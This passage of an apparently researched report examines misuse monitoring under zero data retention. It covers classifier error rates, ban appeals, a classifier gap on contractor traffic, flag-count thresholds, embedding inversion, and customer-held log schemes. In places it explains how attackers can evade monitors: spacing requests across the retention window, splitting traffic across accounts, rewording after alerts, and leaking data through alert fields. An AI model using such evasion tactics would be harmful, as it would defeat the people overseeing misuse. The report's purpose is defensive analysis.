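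Some customers may agree to let the provider keep and read a sample of their text. Reviewers can then label alarms on real traffic as correct or false and see which kinds of work cause the false ones. They can also look for misses by reading requests that scored just below the threshold. If they read one in ten of these and find two harmful requests, they can estimate that there are about 20 misses in that band. Misses with very low scores are almost impossible to find this way. Customers who agree probably have less sensitive text than those who refuse, and someone planning an attack has a strong reason to refuse.

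Reviewers can't settle every case, even when they can read the text. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The company could not be certain whether the people involved intended harm, and those in its published case studies were working scientists. Wrong judgments in such cases distort error estimates when real cases are rare. Suppose reviewers correctly identify the 81 real cases in the two-stage example but also mistake 5 percent of the 1,000 false alarms for harmful requests. They would count 131 real cases and put the share of correct alarms at 12 percent instead of 7.5 percent.

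A provider that applies error rates from consumer traffic to a ZDR customer can correct for differences in subject matter. It measures the error rate for each kind of request and weights it by that kind's share of the customer's traffic. The Google DeepMind probe described earlier wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests and 6.7 percent of security questions that resembled attacks. If such security questions made up 1 percent of consumer requests and the rest were ordinary coding, the combined rate would be about 0.8 percent. If they made up 30 percent of a security company's requests, it would be 2.5 percent. An inline classifier can count the requests of each kind without storing them. The correction fails if requests of the same kind are harder to classify in business traffic than in consumer traffic.

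Tools such as Clio can also help find classifier errors, but they too need text to work on.

### What appeals reveal about bans

Appeals suit ZDR because the customer usually still has the text and can choose to show it to the provider. The provider gets evidence about a disputed decision without having stored anything itself. It should expect customers to send the parts that help their case.

Anthropic (2026) published figures for the second half of 2025 on its Transparency Hub, and in July it published figures for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in the table are calculated from these figures.

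| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturned as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

A false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that get banned. Anthropic's can't be calculated from these figures because they don't include the number of harmless accounts, so the 0.12 percent for late 2025 isn't its false positive rate. At best, appeals could show what share of bans were wrong.

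They don't show that either, because more than 96 percent of bans led to no appeal. Some users who did not appeal may have known they had broken the rules, or had opened another account. Others may have been innocent but thought an appeal wasn't worth the trouble. The number of wrongful bans in late 2025 was 1,700 if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, but about 47,000 if users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. The true number could be higher still, since reviewers can uphold a wrongful ban.

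The figures also include bans that may not have started with a safety classifier, because Anthropic bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported regions as well as for misuse. Some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period. The table omits users who had a request blocked by a classifier but kept their accounts.

The success rate of appeals roughly tripled between the two periods while the number of bans rose nearly eightfold. Anthropic may have started banning on weaker evidence, or its reviewers may have become more willing to grant appeals, and the totals don't show which. A breakdown by reason for the ban would help, as would an independent review of a random sample of bans that nobody appealed, but neither would show how many harmful accounts were never banned.

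### When the classifier never runs

If a share *c* of harmful requests reaches a classifier with recall *R*, the system's recall is *c* × *R*. An unguarded route that carries little ordinary traffic can still lower *c* a lot if attackers learn about it.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes about 133 million contractor exchanges that ran without the blocking biological classifiers. The gap covered all traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. An Anthropic report on its safeguards lists real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate defences, but on these platforms an internal-use flag disabled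 both the blocking and the logging of alarms, so no alarms reached reviewers.

It is unclear how Anthropic discovered the gap. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) places the discovery after the company's previous risk report, from February, which had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that the contractors who obtained an API key had exploited a flaw on the same platforms. The Next Web describes both incidents but does not say that one led to the discovery of the other. The classifiers' alarms can't have revealed the gap, since nothing recorded them.

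Anthropic did use retained transcripts for the later review, as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Claude Sonnet 5 examined every message from the human participants and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming by others. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential for both good and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

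That is reassuring, but less conclusive than the 133 million figure might make it seem. The published results do not include Sonnet 5's recall in this search. Anthropic could have used the red-teaming transcripts to help estimate it, by comparing the 378 that were flagged with the number of biological attacks the red-teamers tried. The red-teaming label also does not prove good intentions. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026, one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person, including as a red-teamer. Even if none of the 30 sampled transcripts contained misuse, up to about 35 of the 378 could have, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

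Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It still raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and said that other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

Simple counts could have revealed the gap much sooner without stored text, although reviewing what went through it did require stored text. The contractors sent about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the 0.05 percent refusal rate that Anthropic later measured on other traffic, the classifiers should have raised about 200 alarms a day, but they recorded none. An even simpler check is to log every classifier run, whatever the verdict, and compare the number of runs with the number of requests on each route. A mismatch would reveal the failure on the first day without anyone reading a prompt. This check would miss a classifier that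 runs but receives only part of each prompt, so the provider should also send planted test requests through every route, with the same flags and account settings as the real traffic.

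## Keeping safety verdicts and counts instead of text

A provider can keep its classifier's verdict on a prompt after discarding the prompt itself. A single verdict is weak evidence because most flags are false alarms, but many verdicts on one account can together be strong evidence, as long as the classifier flags a misuser's requests more often than other people's.

### What a verdict record contains

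OpenAI publishes the format of one kind of record, an alert that an agent may have unintentionally accessed, transferred or destroyed data. According to OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, each alert contains a category, the time, the model, the request and response IDs, and whether OpenAI registered a block. It also has a field for a written reason, which is empty for ZDR requests. Leaving the field empty loses little information, because OpenAI derives the reason from the category, and in OpenAI's example the reason only repeats the category.

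A record of suspected misuse by a user could contain similar fields and a few more:

| Field | How it helps the provider | What it may reveal about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Category and severity | Separates a suspected weapons request from spam | The likely subject of the request |
| Time | Shows bursts of repeated attempts | Working hours and habits |
| Token counts | Show sudden changes in how an account uses the model | The rough length of a document |
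| Hashed end-user ID | Links one person's requests | The person's identity, if someone can match the hash |
| Request ID | Lets the customer find the text in its own logs | Nothing without those logs |
| Classifier version | Makes verdicts from before and after an update comparable | Nothing |

In its article on ZDR agreements, Anthropic gives no time limit for keeping classifier results under those agreements. The seven-year limit on keeping scores for flagged chats comes from its general commercial terms.

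OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their content, but this choice does not apply to "system data", which includes metadata and usage statistics without customer content. OpenAI does not say whether classifier outputs count as system data. If they do, a hospital's text could stay in Europe while the verdicts on it go elsewhere.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1 percent of an ordinary account's requests and 2 percent of a misuser's. Over 500 requests, the ordinary account would average 0.5 flags and the misuser 10. If the provider raises an alarm at five flags, it catches about 97 percent of such misusers and gets false alarms on about 17 in 100,000 ordinary accounts.

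These figures come from the binomial distribution. For *n* requests, each with an independent probability *p* of a flag, the chance of at least *k* flags is:

P(at least k) = 1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* requests get a flag.

If 10 of 100,000 accounts belong to misusers, an alarm for every flagged request would go off about 50,000 times, and only about 100 of those alarms would concern misusers. If the provider stores a count of flagged requests for each account, it can use the same classifier to pick out only the accounts with at least five flags. About 27 accounts meet that threshold, and about 10 of them belong to misusers.

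The exact count matters a great deal near the threshold. In this example, an account with five flags has about a 2 percent chance of belonging to a misuser. With six flags the chance is 33 percent, and with seven it is 91 percent. A provider could therefore watch an account at five flags and contact the customer at seven.

All of this depends on how often the classifier flags the misuser's requests. The next table shows results for different rates, with the alarm kept at five flags in 500 requests.

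| Share of the misuser's requests flagged | Expected flags | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 97% |
| 1% | 5 | 56% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 11% |
| 0.1%, the same as an ordinary account | 0.5 | 0.017% |

In the last row, the gain disappears because the misuser's account collects flags at the same rate as any other, and counting for longer does not help. Someone who plans a break-in through innocuous technical questions could have the same count as a software developer.

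### When the count misleads

The example assumes that all ordinary accounts have the same flag rate. Suppose instead that one ordinary account in 1,000 belongs to, say, a toxicology laboratory, whose harmless questions set off the classifier 2 percent of the time. Among 100,000 accounts, these laboratories would add about 97 false alarms to the existing 17, and only about 8 percent of alarms would then be correct. The provider can compare each laboratory with its own past or with similar businesses, but someone who has misused the system in the same way since signing up will also look normal compared with their own past.

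Under ZDR, a classifier that reads the whole resent conversation history each time can wrongly flag one odd sentence in the first message on every later turn as well. One mistake in a ten-turn chat could then produce ten flags and take an innocent user well past the threshold. Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged requests solves this, but the provider needs a way to recognise a conversation without storing it. It could use a session number from the customer's software or keep a hash of the opening message.

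Updating the classifier can also make the flag count misleading. If the false positive rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the share of ordinary accounts that reach five flags rises roughly a hundredfold, from 17 to about 1,840 in 100,000. A provider that changes its classifier therefore has to recalculate the alarm threshold, and it should not count old flags towards the new total without adjusting them.

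Counts also need a time limit. After 5,000 requests, about 56 percent of ordinary accounts would have collected five flags. The provider could count only flags from the latest 500 requests, but a misuser could then push old flags out of the count by sending harmless requests. In the example, about 156 unflagged requests cancel the evidence from one flag. A limit measured in days is harder to manipulate this way but puts heavy users at a greater disadvantage, so a provider might use both.

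### Telling end users apart

A company that serves thousands of people through one API key needs a separate count of flags for each person. If its account sends a million requests a month, ordinary use produces about 1,000 flags, give or take about 32 by chance. In the account's total, ten flags from one misuser would be too few to distinguish from that variation, but they would be visible in that person's own count.

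OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send a safety identifier with each request. This is a string that stays the same for each end user, such as a hash of their username or email address. For visitors who have not logged in, developers can instead send a session ID, which lasts only as long as the visit. According to OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier*, safety identifiers are optional and replace an older "user" field.

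OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and responds when an organisation repeatedly reaches a high level. The organisation gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the model. These steps need only verdicts and dates, so OpenAI could carry them out without storing text. OpenAI does not say how many requests count as "repeatedly".

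With an identifier, OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole organisation. It may first delay the answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the identifier completely. These restrictions currently apply to suspicious biology or chemistry activity. OpenAI cannot yet unblock an identifier, so a customer that finds a mistake would presumably have to give the user a new one. A blocked user can also get a new identifier by opening another account with the customer, so OpenAI asks customers to prevent this.

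Anthropic has two ways to identify end users. A request can include a random or hashed user ID, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse. Anthropic's *User Profiles* explains that the customer can also register a profile and attach its ID to each request. According to *List User Profiles*, a profile can include the person's country, account status, sign-up date, and hashes of their name and email address. Anthropic does not verify these details, so their accuracy depends on the customer. A dishonest customer could spread one person's requests over a hundred invented users.

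Many requests also pass through intermediaries. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, hashes the user ID a developer supplies together with other information and sends the hash to the provider. According to OpenRouter's *User tracking*, requests without an ID share one identity for the whole account, so one user's misuse can get everyone blocked. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how its gateway, a similar service, passes the identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta in the field each company uses. Neither service helps providers tell users apart if the developer doesn't send an identifier.

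Cloud platforms can split a user's safety record between companies. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider processes the data, and Anthropic refers customers to that provider's retention rules. A user with many flags on Anthropic's own API may therefore have none on a cloud platform, unless the companies share verdicts.

Even without an intermediary, a misuser can reset the count by opening new accounts. If the misuser in the example splits the 500 requests equally among five accounts, each account will receive two flags on average. The chance that at least one account reaches five flags is about 23 percent, compared with 97 percent if a single account sends all 500 requests. Recognising that the accounts belong together is a problem for cross-session monitoring.

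### Checking a count without the text

A provider that has only five entries marked "hacking, medium severity" cannot tell a penetration tester from someone using a stolen key, and it has no text to show a customer who objects. The request IDs help if the customer has kept its own logs. If the customer is a reseller whose clients also do not want their text kept, nobody can check the count.

Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions makes its counts easier to check, because reviewers may still have the text behind a flag. The exception also covers organisations that use the coding tool Claude Code under ZDR, according to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing instead gives the company a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.

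If the classifier has no category for a harm, that harm leaves hardly any trace in the records. Usage counts can sometimes help, because a thief with a stolen key might raise an account's traffic from 200 requests a night to 50,000. But a hospital that has just connected a new department could cause the same jump, so the provider has to ask the customer to explain it.

### The privacy cost of records without text

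A verdict record can be personal data even if it contains none of the user's words, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person. "Suspected biological weapons request, high severity" is a serious thing to record about someone, and given the error rates above, it will often be wrong. A nurse whose question about a toxin caused a false alarm might never learn that the record exists, because the provider deals only with the hospital.

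Hashing an email address gives limited protection. Anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match, and a single graphics card can try billions of guesses a second with common hash functions. The customer can prevent this by adding a secret key to the calculation, or by giving each user a random ID and keeping the list that connects IDs to names.

The choice of identifier may have legal consequences. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the people. A verdict attached to a random ID might therefore fall outside the regulation while the provider holds it. The argument is weaker for a verdict attached to an ordinary email hash, since the provider could probably match the hash to an email address.

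Stable identifiers also make it easier to link records. Vercel's gateway sends the same identifier to whichever provider answers, so two providers could compare their records and match those of one person. If several platforms hash email addresses the same way, Anthropic could recognise a person across them. That would help it catch a banned user who moves to another product, but it would also connect the activities of people who have done nothing wrong.

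Embeddings pose a greater risk. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so similar texts have similar lists. Storing embeddings would restore some of the monitoring ability that ZDR removes. The provider could recognise variations of one jailbreak, or search last month's traffic for a newly discovered one, without keeping any prompts.

An embedding can reveal the text it came from. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct a text from its embedding. Their method repeatedly embeds the reconstruction, compares the result with the original embedding and uses the difference to correct the reconstruction. It recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly, as well as people's full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Long prompts are harder to reconstruct word for word, but a partial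 reconstruction could still reveal a name and a diagnosis, since these take up only a few tokens.

This attack needs access to the embedding model, but keeping the model secret may not protect stored embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without needing the same texts embedded by both, and extracted sensitive information about the underlying documents. A customer that has asked for zero retention should therefore treat a stored embedding much like stored text.

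A provider can reduce the risk by computing the embedding in memory, assigning the request to one of, say, 10,000 broad topics and storing only the topic number. That number contains about 13 bits, while a 32-token text needs up to about 500 and a typical embedding has room for tens of thousands. Nobody can reconstruct a prompt from 13 bits, but a topic such as HIV treatment is still sensitive when the record also identifies the person who asked.

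## Holding text briefly under restricted access

Records of a classifier's verdicts are of little use for answering a question that nobody had thought of when the classifier ran, so someone needs to have kept the text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced schemes that keep text for a limited time and restrict who can read it. In the latest versions of these schemes, the customer stores the text and the AI company's software scans it.

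### How long, where and under whose keys

If the hospital agrees to let someone keep its discharge letters for safety monitoring, it and the provider must agree on how long to keep them, where, and under whose encryption keys. They must also decide which program may read the letters, who receives an alert, and who may open a letter afterwards.

The retention window is how long text stays available for analysis or review. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when it finds five suspicious requests from one user in the window, and an attack takes twelve such requests. With a 30-day window, the attacker can avoid the alert by sending one request every eight days, which stretches the attack to 88 days. With a seven-day window, one request every two days is slow enough, and the attack takes 22 days. A longer window slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop them, and it exposes more text if someone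 breaks into the storage.

Who controls the encryption keys can matter more than where the text is stored. Cloud services typically encrypt each file with its own key, then encrypt that key with a master key. If the customer controls the master key, a program must send a request to the customer's key service to unlock a file before reading it. The customer can log each request and withdraw permission at any time. But a program with permission still gets readable text. For example, the set-up instructions for Enterprise Key Management, a separate OpenAI product, allow customers to add their own restrictions as long as OpenAI can still encrypt and decrypt.

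Including an excerpt in an alert would help the recipient recognise a false alarm, but it would also reveal part of a patient's letter.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention on every platform that offered its Mythos-class models. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models but had to turn on storage in any workspace that used the new ones. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud company.

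Anthropic says it needs to examine many requests together, which is a reason to keep text for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes this point about the company's later announcement, in which Anthropic says only that detection needs "a meaningful period of time".

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access goes into a log that they cannot alter or suppress. Eligible organisations can choose to receive their own access records and manage the encryption keys. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days, with the usual exceptions for flagged text and legal obligations.

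Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation also declined because it tests models on secret questions and did not want to expose them. Anthropic had written in its August risk report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", as Axios reported.

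### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions while its employees cannot access the text. In an example that Axios quoted, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, told reporters that a user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect.

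The system scans text in customer-controlled storage. This storage is in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys and access rules, and the provider's automated monitoring is allowed to read it. When the software detects a possible risk, it sends the customer the full alert but sends OpenAI only the category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. To contest the decision, the customer has to investigate in its own systems and choose what to share. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given little detail about how it would handle false positives.

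OpenAI began the rollout in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). Its developer documentation now cites a technical white paper on the system and describes two versions of the system. The first, ZDR with Private Safety Processing, requires customers to set up their own storage. Under the second, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and rules out human review unless the law requires it.

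In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store text itself under customer-controlled keys. The documentation's short description of Private Retention doesn't say who controls the keys, and OpenAI directs readers to an appendix of the white paper for more detail.

OpenAI can also impose Private Retention on a customer that hasn't asked for it, after giving written notice. It can impose Safety Retention, the mode that lets its staff read flagged text, in the same way, but only when there is a severe risk to investigate or prevent. Private Retention has no such condition, so a hospital that has signed up for ZDR could be notified in writing that OpenAI will store some of its text.

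Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. A sample exposes less text but is poorly suited to finding patterns across requests. OpenAI doesn't state in its documentation what share of requests it samples. If it kept a random 10 percent of unflagged requests, it would have a 1 percent chance of keeping both requests in Houze's example.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

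Anthropic announced its alternative on 1 September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR until the system was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for almost twelve weeks they could do without the storage that Anthropic had called essential in August. Anthropic may have thought these customers were unlikely to seriously misuse the models, or it may not have wanted to lose them.

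Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the customer provides storage at Amazon or Google. The system writes encrypted records there, which can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic promptly deletes its temporary copies.

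According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, the cloud company then runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" with the category of harm, the case status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, which also receives an alert but cannot open the text.

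These accounts do not make clear how the security team reads the flagged transcripts. Abdullahi describes the team reviewing them, but Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the stored records directly. The team may have a special tool for opening the records, or may have to look up the IDs in its own logs. Anthropic may have chosen the protected format to keep customers from copying the model's reasoning, which it also guards elsewhere.

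On Anthropic's own platform, EFS has much the same gaps in coverage as ordinary ZDR, such as uploaded files, batch results and Managed Agents. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come. The Stack wrote in September that customers would set their own retention policies, but Metz reported in November that Anthropic still required 30 days of retention.

A scan after the event can't stop the first request in an attack, so the inline classifiers still have to do that. How much damage an attacker can do depends on the time between scans and on how quickly the customer responds to an alert.

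Storage is the smaller part of the cost. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, and its head of frontier safeguards, Jon Turow, told Metz that he expected the storage fees to be "immaterial". A rough calculation supports him. A million requests a day at 20 kilobytes each add up to 600 gigabytes over 30 days, and storing that much costs about $14 a month at 2.3 cents a gigabyte. Long agent transcripts could make the bill many times larger, but it would still be modest.

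Staff time is more expensive. Suppose a bank has 50,000 sessions a day, the system wrongly flags one in 10,000, and each case takes half an hour to clear. Someone then spends two and a half hours a day on false alarms. Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers would have done that work.

The table compares the five arrangements. It leaves out OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images, which applies even under ZDR.

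| Arrangement | Text kept | Where | Whose keys | Who at the AI company may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | All prompts and outputs for 30 days, longer after a flag | Anthropic or the cloud platform | The customer's as an option for eligible organisations | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Covered prompts and outputs for 30 days | Customer's cloud account | Customer's | Nobody, if the customer opts for fully automated review |
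| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and outputs; no period in the main documentation | Customer-controlled storage | Customer's | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | Flagged text and a sample of requests | OpenAI | Not specified in the main documentation | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Flagged text | OpenAI | Not specified in the main documentation | OpenAI's reviewers |

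### How a program can read text that staff can't

Software has to decrypt text before scanning it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes between a company whose employees can't read the text and one whose systems can't. An engineer who can change the scanning program, or copy the key it uses, could read everything the program reads. Access rules and logs discourage this, but they depend on the company enforcing them.

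A trusted execution environment gives stronger protection because its hardware isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can prove which program is running. The processor loads the program into a region of memory that it encrypts, so administrators and the operating system cannot read it. The processor also computes a hash of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code.

Remote attestation lets a computer elsewhere check that hash. Suppose the hospital's key service must check the monitor before unlocking any letters. It sends the machine a random number. The processor uses a key certified by the chip's manufacturer to sign this number together with the program's hash and a public key created inside the isolated region. The service verifies the signature and checks that the number is the one it just sent, which rules out a recording of an earlier reply. It then compares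 the hash with that of the program the hospital approved. If they match, it encrypts the storage key so that only the program in the isolated region can use it.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a similar procedure for protecting a language model from the company whose machines it runs on. The model's owner releases the decryption key only after attestation succeeds. Large models need graphics processors to run fast, so the isolation has to include those too.

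Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to establish that the program is harmless. One way is to limit what it can send out. An alert with 20 possible categories and five severity levels carries at most 6.6 bits. A program secretly designed to leak text could spread it over many alerts, but 10,000 of them would carry only about 8 kilobytes. It could leak more through the timing of the alerts or through extra fields such as transcript IDs, so a careful design would restrict those too.

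A provider has good reason not to publish its whole monitor, because attackers could practise against it. It could instead publish only a small program that controls the output and loads the secret classifier as data. Outsiders could then confirm that the program lets no text out, but they would not know what the classifier looks for. The provider could extend its monitoring from cyberattacks to, for example, customers building a competing model without anyone outside noticing.

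Updates are another problem because each new version of the program has a new hash. A provider that discovers a jailbreak wants a new classifier running the same day, but a bank may take weeks to approve new software. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of using this kind of hardware for safety checks.

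### Which designs use this hardware

OpenAI uses it for Private Inference, a companion to Private Safety Processing. Private Inference hides prompts from the company even while the model processes them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. The company began testing with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026, according to *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026). A safety classifier outside the isolated hardware would be unable to read the prompts, so the safety checks will have to run inside it.

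It is less certain what protects the stored text during a safety scan. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions trusted execution environments or attestation. OpenAI's statement that its employees have no copy of the customer's keys does not explain how the software gets to use them. Tetali's talk suggests that the company is at least considering attested hardware for this purpose. A customer should check the white paper for the answer before signing.

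EFS restricts access partly by having the cloud company run Anthropic's software, so an Anthropic employee would presumably have no direct access to the machine. The hospital would have to trust the cloud company to run the right program and Anthropic to have written one that does not leak.

Trusted hardware isn't enough if outsiders can't inspect the program it runs. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper about an open design for running language models on such hardware, criticises Google's Private AI Compute because Google publishes neither the source code nor the compiled program. The paper also describes an Anthropic white paper on isolated hardware as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that even with an open program, users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the companies that operate the network,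 and abuse-monitoring systems, which have to read the text.

### Whether customer-held logs count as zero retention

If ZDR means that the provider stores no text after it returns a response, then EFS and OpenAI's customer-controlled storage both qualify, provided the temporary copies are actually deleted. Private Retention doesn't qualify, because OpenAI holds the text. OpenAI's documentation is consistent with this because it treats Private Retention as a replacement for ZDR.

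Some customers want no copy of their data to exist anywhere. A law firm that keeps no logs of its own may have chosen ZDR for this reason, but under EFS it has to create a 30-day archive of its most sensitive work. Exame also notes that records still exist under EFS, which changes who keeps them and controls access.

The archive creates new risks for the firm. Someone who breaks into its cloud account might steal the records, although the encryption would help if the thief did not also get the keys. An opponent in a lawsuit could ask a court to order the firm to hand over the records. In the *New York Times*' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never had their data.

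It is unclear whether a court could make Anthropic produce logs from a customer's account. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raised this question in September and found that neither company had addressed it. US courts can order a party to produce documents it controls as well as those it holds. A litigant might argue that Anthropic controls logs that its software reads every day. Anthropic could reply that its software can send only alerts out of the account, and that the customer can withdraw access at any time.

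Holding text briefly adds little risk for an organisation that already logs all its AI tools' activity, as many banks do, but much more for one that has deliberately kept nothing.

### If the customer is the misuser

Customer-controlled storage works best when the customer wants to catch the person responsible. For example, a bank whose employee uses Claude to write malware will probably act on a Safety Case. Its security team knows who the employee is and whether anyone authorised the work. Anthropic's reviewers could only have guessed these things from the text.

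If the whole company is a front for attackers, the attackers receive the alert. It gives them the IDs of the flagged transcripts, so they can change their wording and try again. Anthropic also receives an alert and can suspend the account, but it sees only a category and some metadata. If the attackers send a plausible explanation, no one at Anthropic can check it against what they asked the model to do.

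A dishonest customer could also delete the records or withdraw the monitor's access to the keys. The provider can notice a complete failure easily, because its scans stop working. Noticing a few missing records takes more care. One solution is a hash chain, in which the provider combines each new record with the previous hash:

h(t) = H(h(t − 1), r(t))

Here *r*(t) is the new record, *H* is a hash function and *h*(t) is the result, typically 32 bytes long. The provider keeps the latest value and discards the text. At the next scan, its software recalculates the chain from the customer's storage, and the result won't match the stored value if anyone has deleted or changed a record. Starting a new chain each day lets the customer delete old records on schedule. Neither company's announcement mentions a check of this kind. If the customer deleted records after an attack, the check would reveal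 the deletion, but nobody could find out what the records contained.

Ignoring an alert is even easier, because the September announcement sets no deadline for a reply. When a customer does reply, Anthropic relies on the customer's own account of what happened. A provider could suspend accounts that don't respond, but with a short deadline it would also suspend a small hospital whose only security engineer is on holiday. OpenAI has the same problem, since it also sees only a category and severity unless the customer agrees to share more.

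Separate storage may also make it harder to link attacks on different customers. If a group spreads its activity evenly across stolen keys from five companies, each company's archive holds about a fifth of it. A monitor that reads each archive separately might not find enough in any of them to raise an alert. Anthropic says storage is needed to correlate data "across time and accounts", but doesn't explain in its announcement how EFS does this when the accounts belong to different customers.

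### Why stolen credentials are the favourable case

When a thief uses a company's API key, both the company and the provider want to stop it, and the company has a financial reason to respond because it pays for the thief's usage. The company can check whether its own software sent the suspicious requests, and it can cancel the key within minutes. A thief with only the API key can't delete the evidence, because the key doesn't give access to the storage where the requests are kept.

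Stored text also helps with detection. Suppose the hospital sends 200 requests a night and a thief adds 50. The increase alone could come from a busy evening on the wards. But if the hospital's requests contain discharge letters and the thief is asking how to move through a company's network, software that compares the text will find two unrelated kinds of work under one key.

Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials, though it doesn't say how much. That share matters for judging EFS. If most serious misuse of business accounts comes from thieves and rogue employees, sending the alert to the customer may work better than having Anthropic review it. If most of it comes from companies set up to carry out the misuse, the customer's control over the evidence is a serious weakness. Approving each customer individually should keep some of those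 companies out.

### Checking the claims from outside

A customer can check part of the arrangement for itself. Its key service should record decryption requests during scans and at no other time, and scans should fail if the customer withdraws permission on a test account. The customer can also measure how much data leaves its storage. A program that runs inside the customer's cloud region and sends out only alerts should transfer a few kilobytes, even after reading hundreds of gigabytes. Anthropic's announcement lists data egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of their storage or network, among the possible costs. The text may therefore leave the customer's cloud for scanning in some set-ups, so a customer should ask where it goes.

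None of these tests covers the AI company's own servers. Unless the model runs on isolated hardware, those servers have to hold a readable prompt while the model answers it. The hospital can't see whether the servers delete the prompt afterwards, but it can rely on the contract, on an auditor with access to the servers, or on attested hardware like the kind OpenAI is testing for Private Inference. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that, as of early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design.

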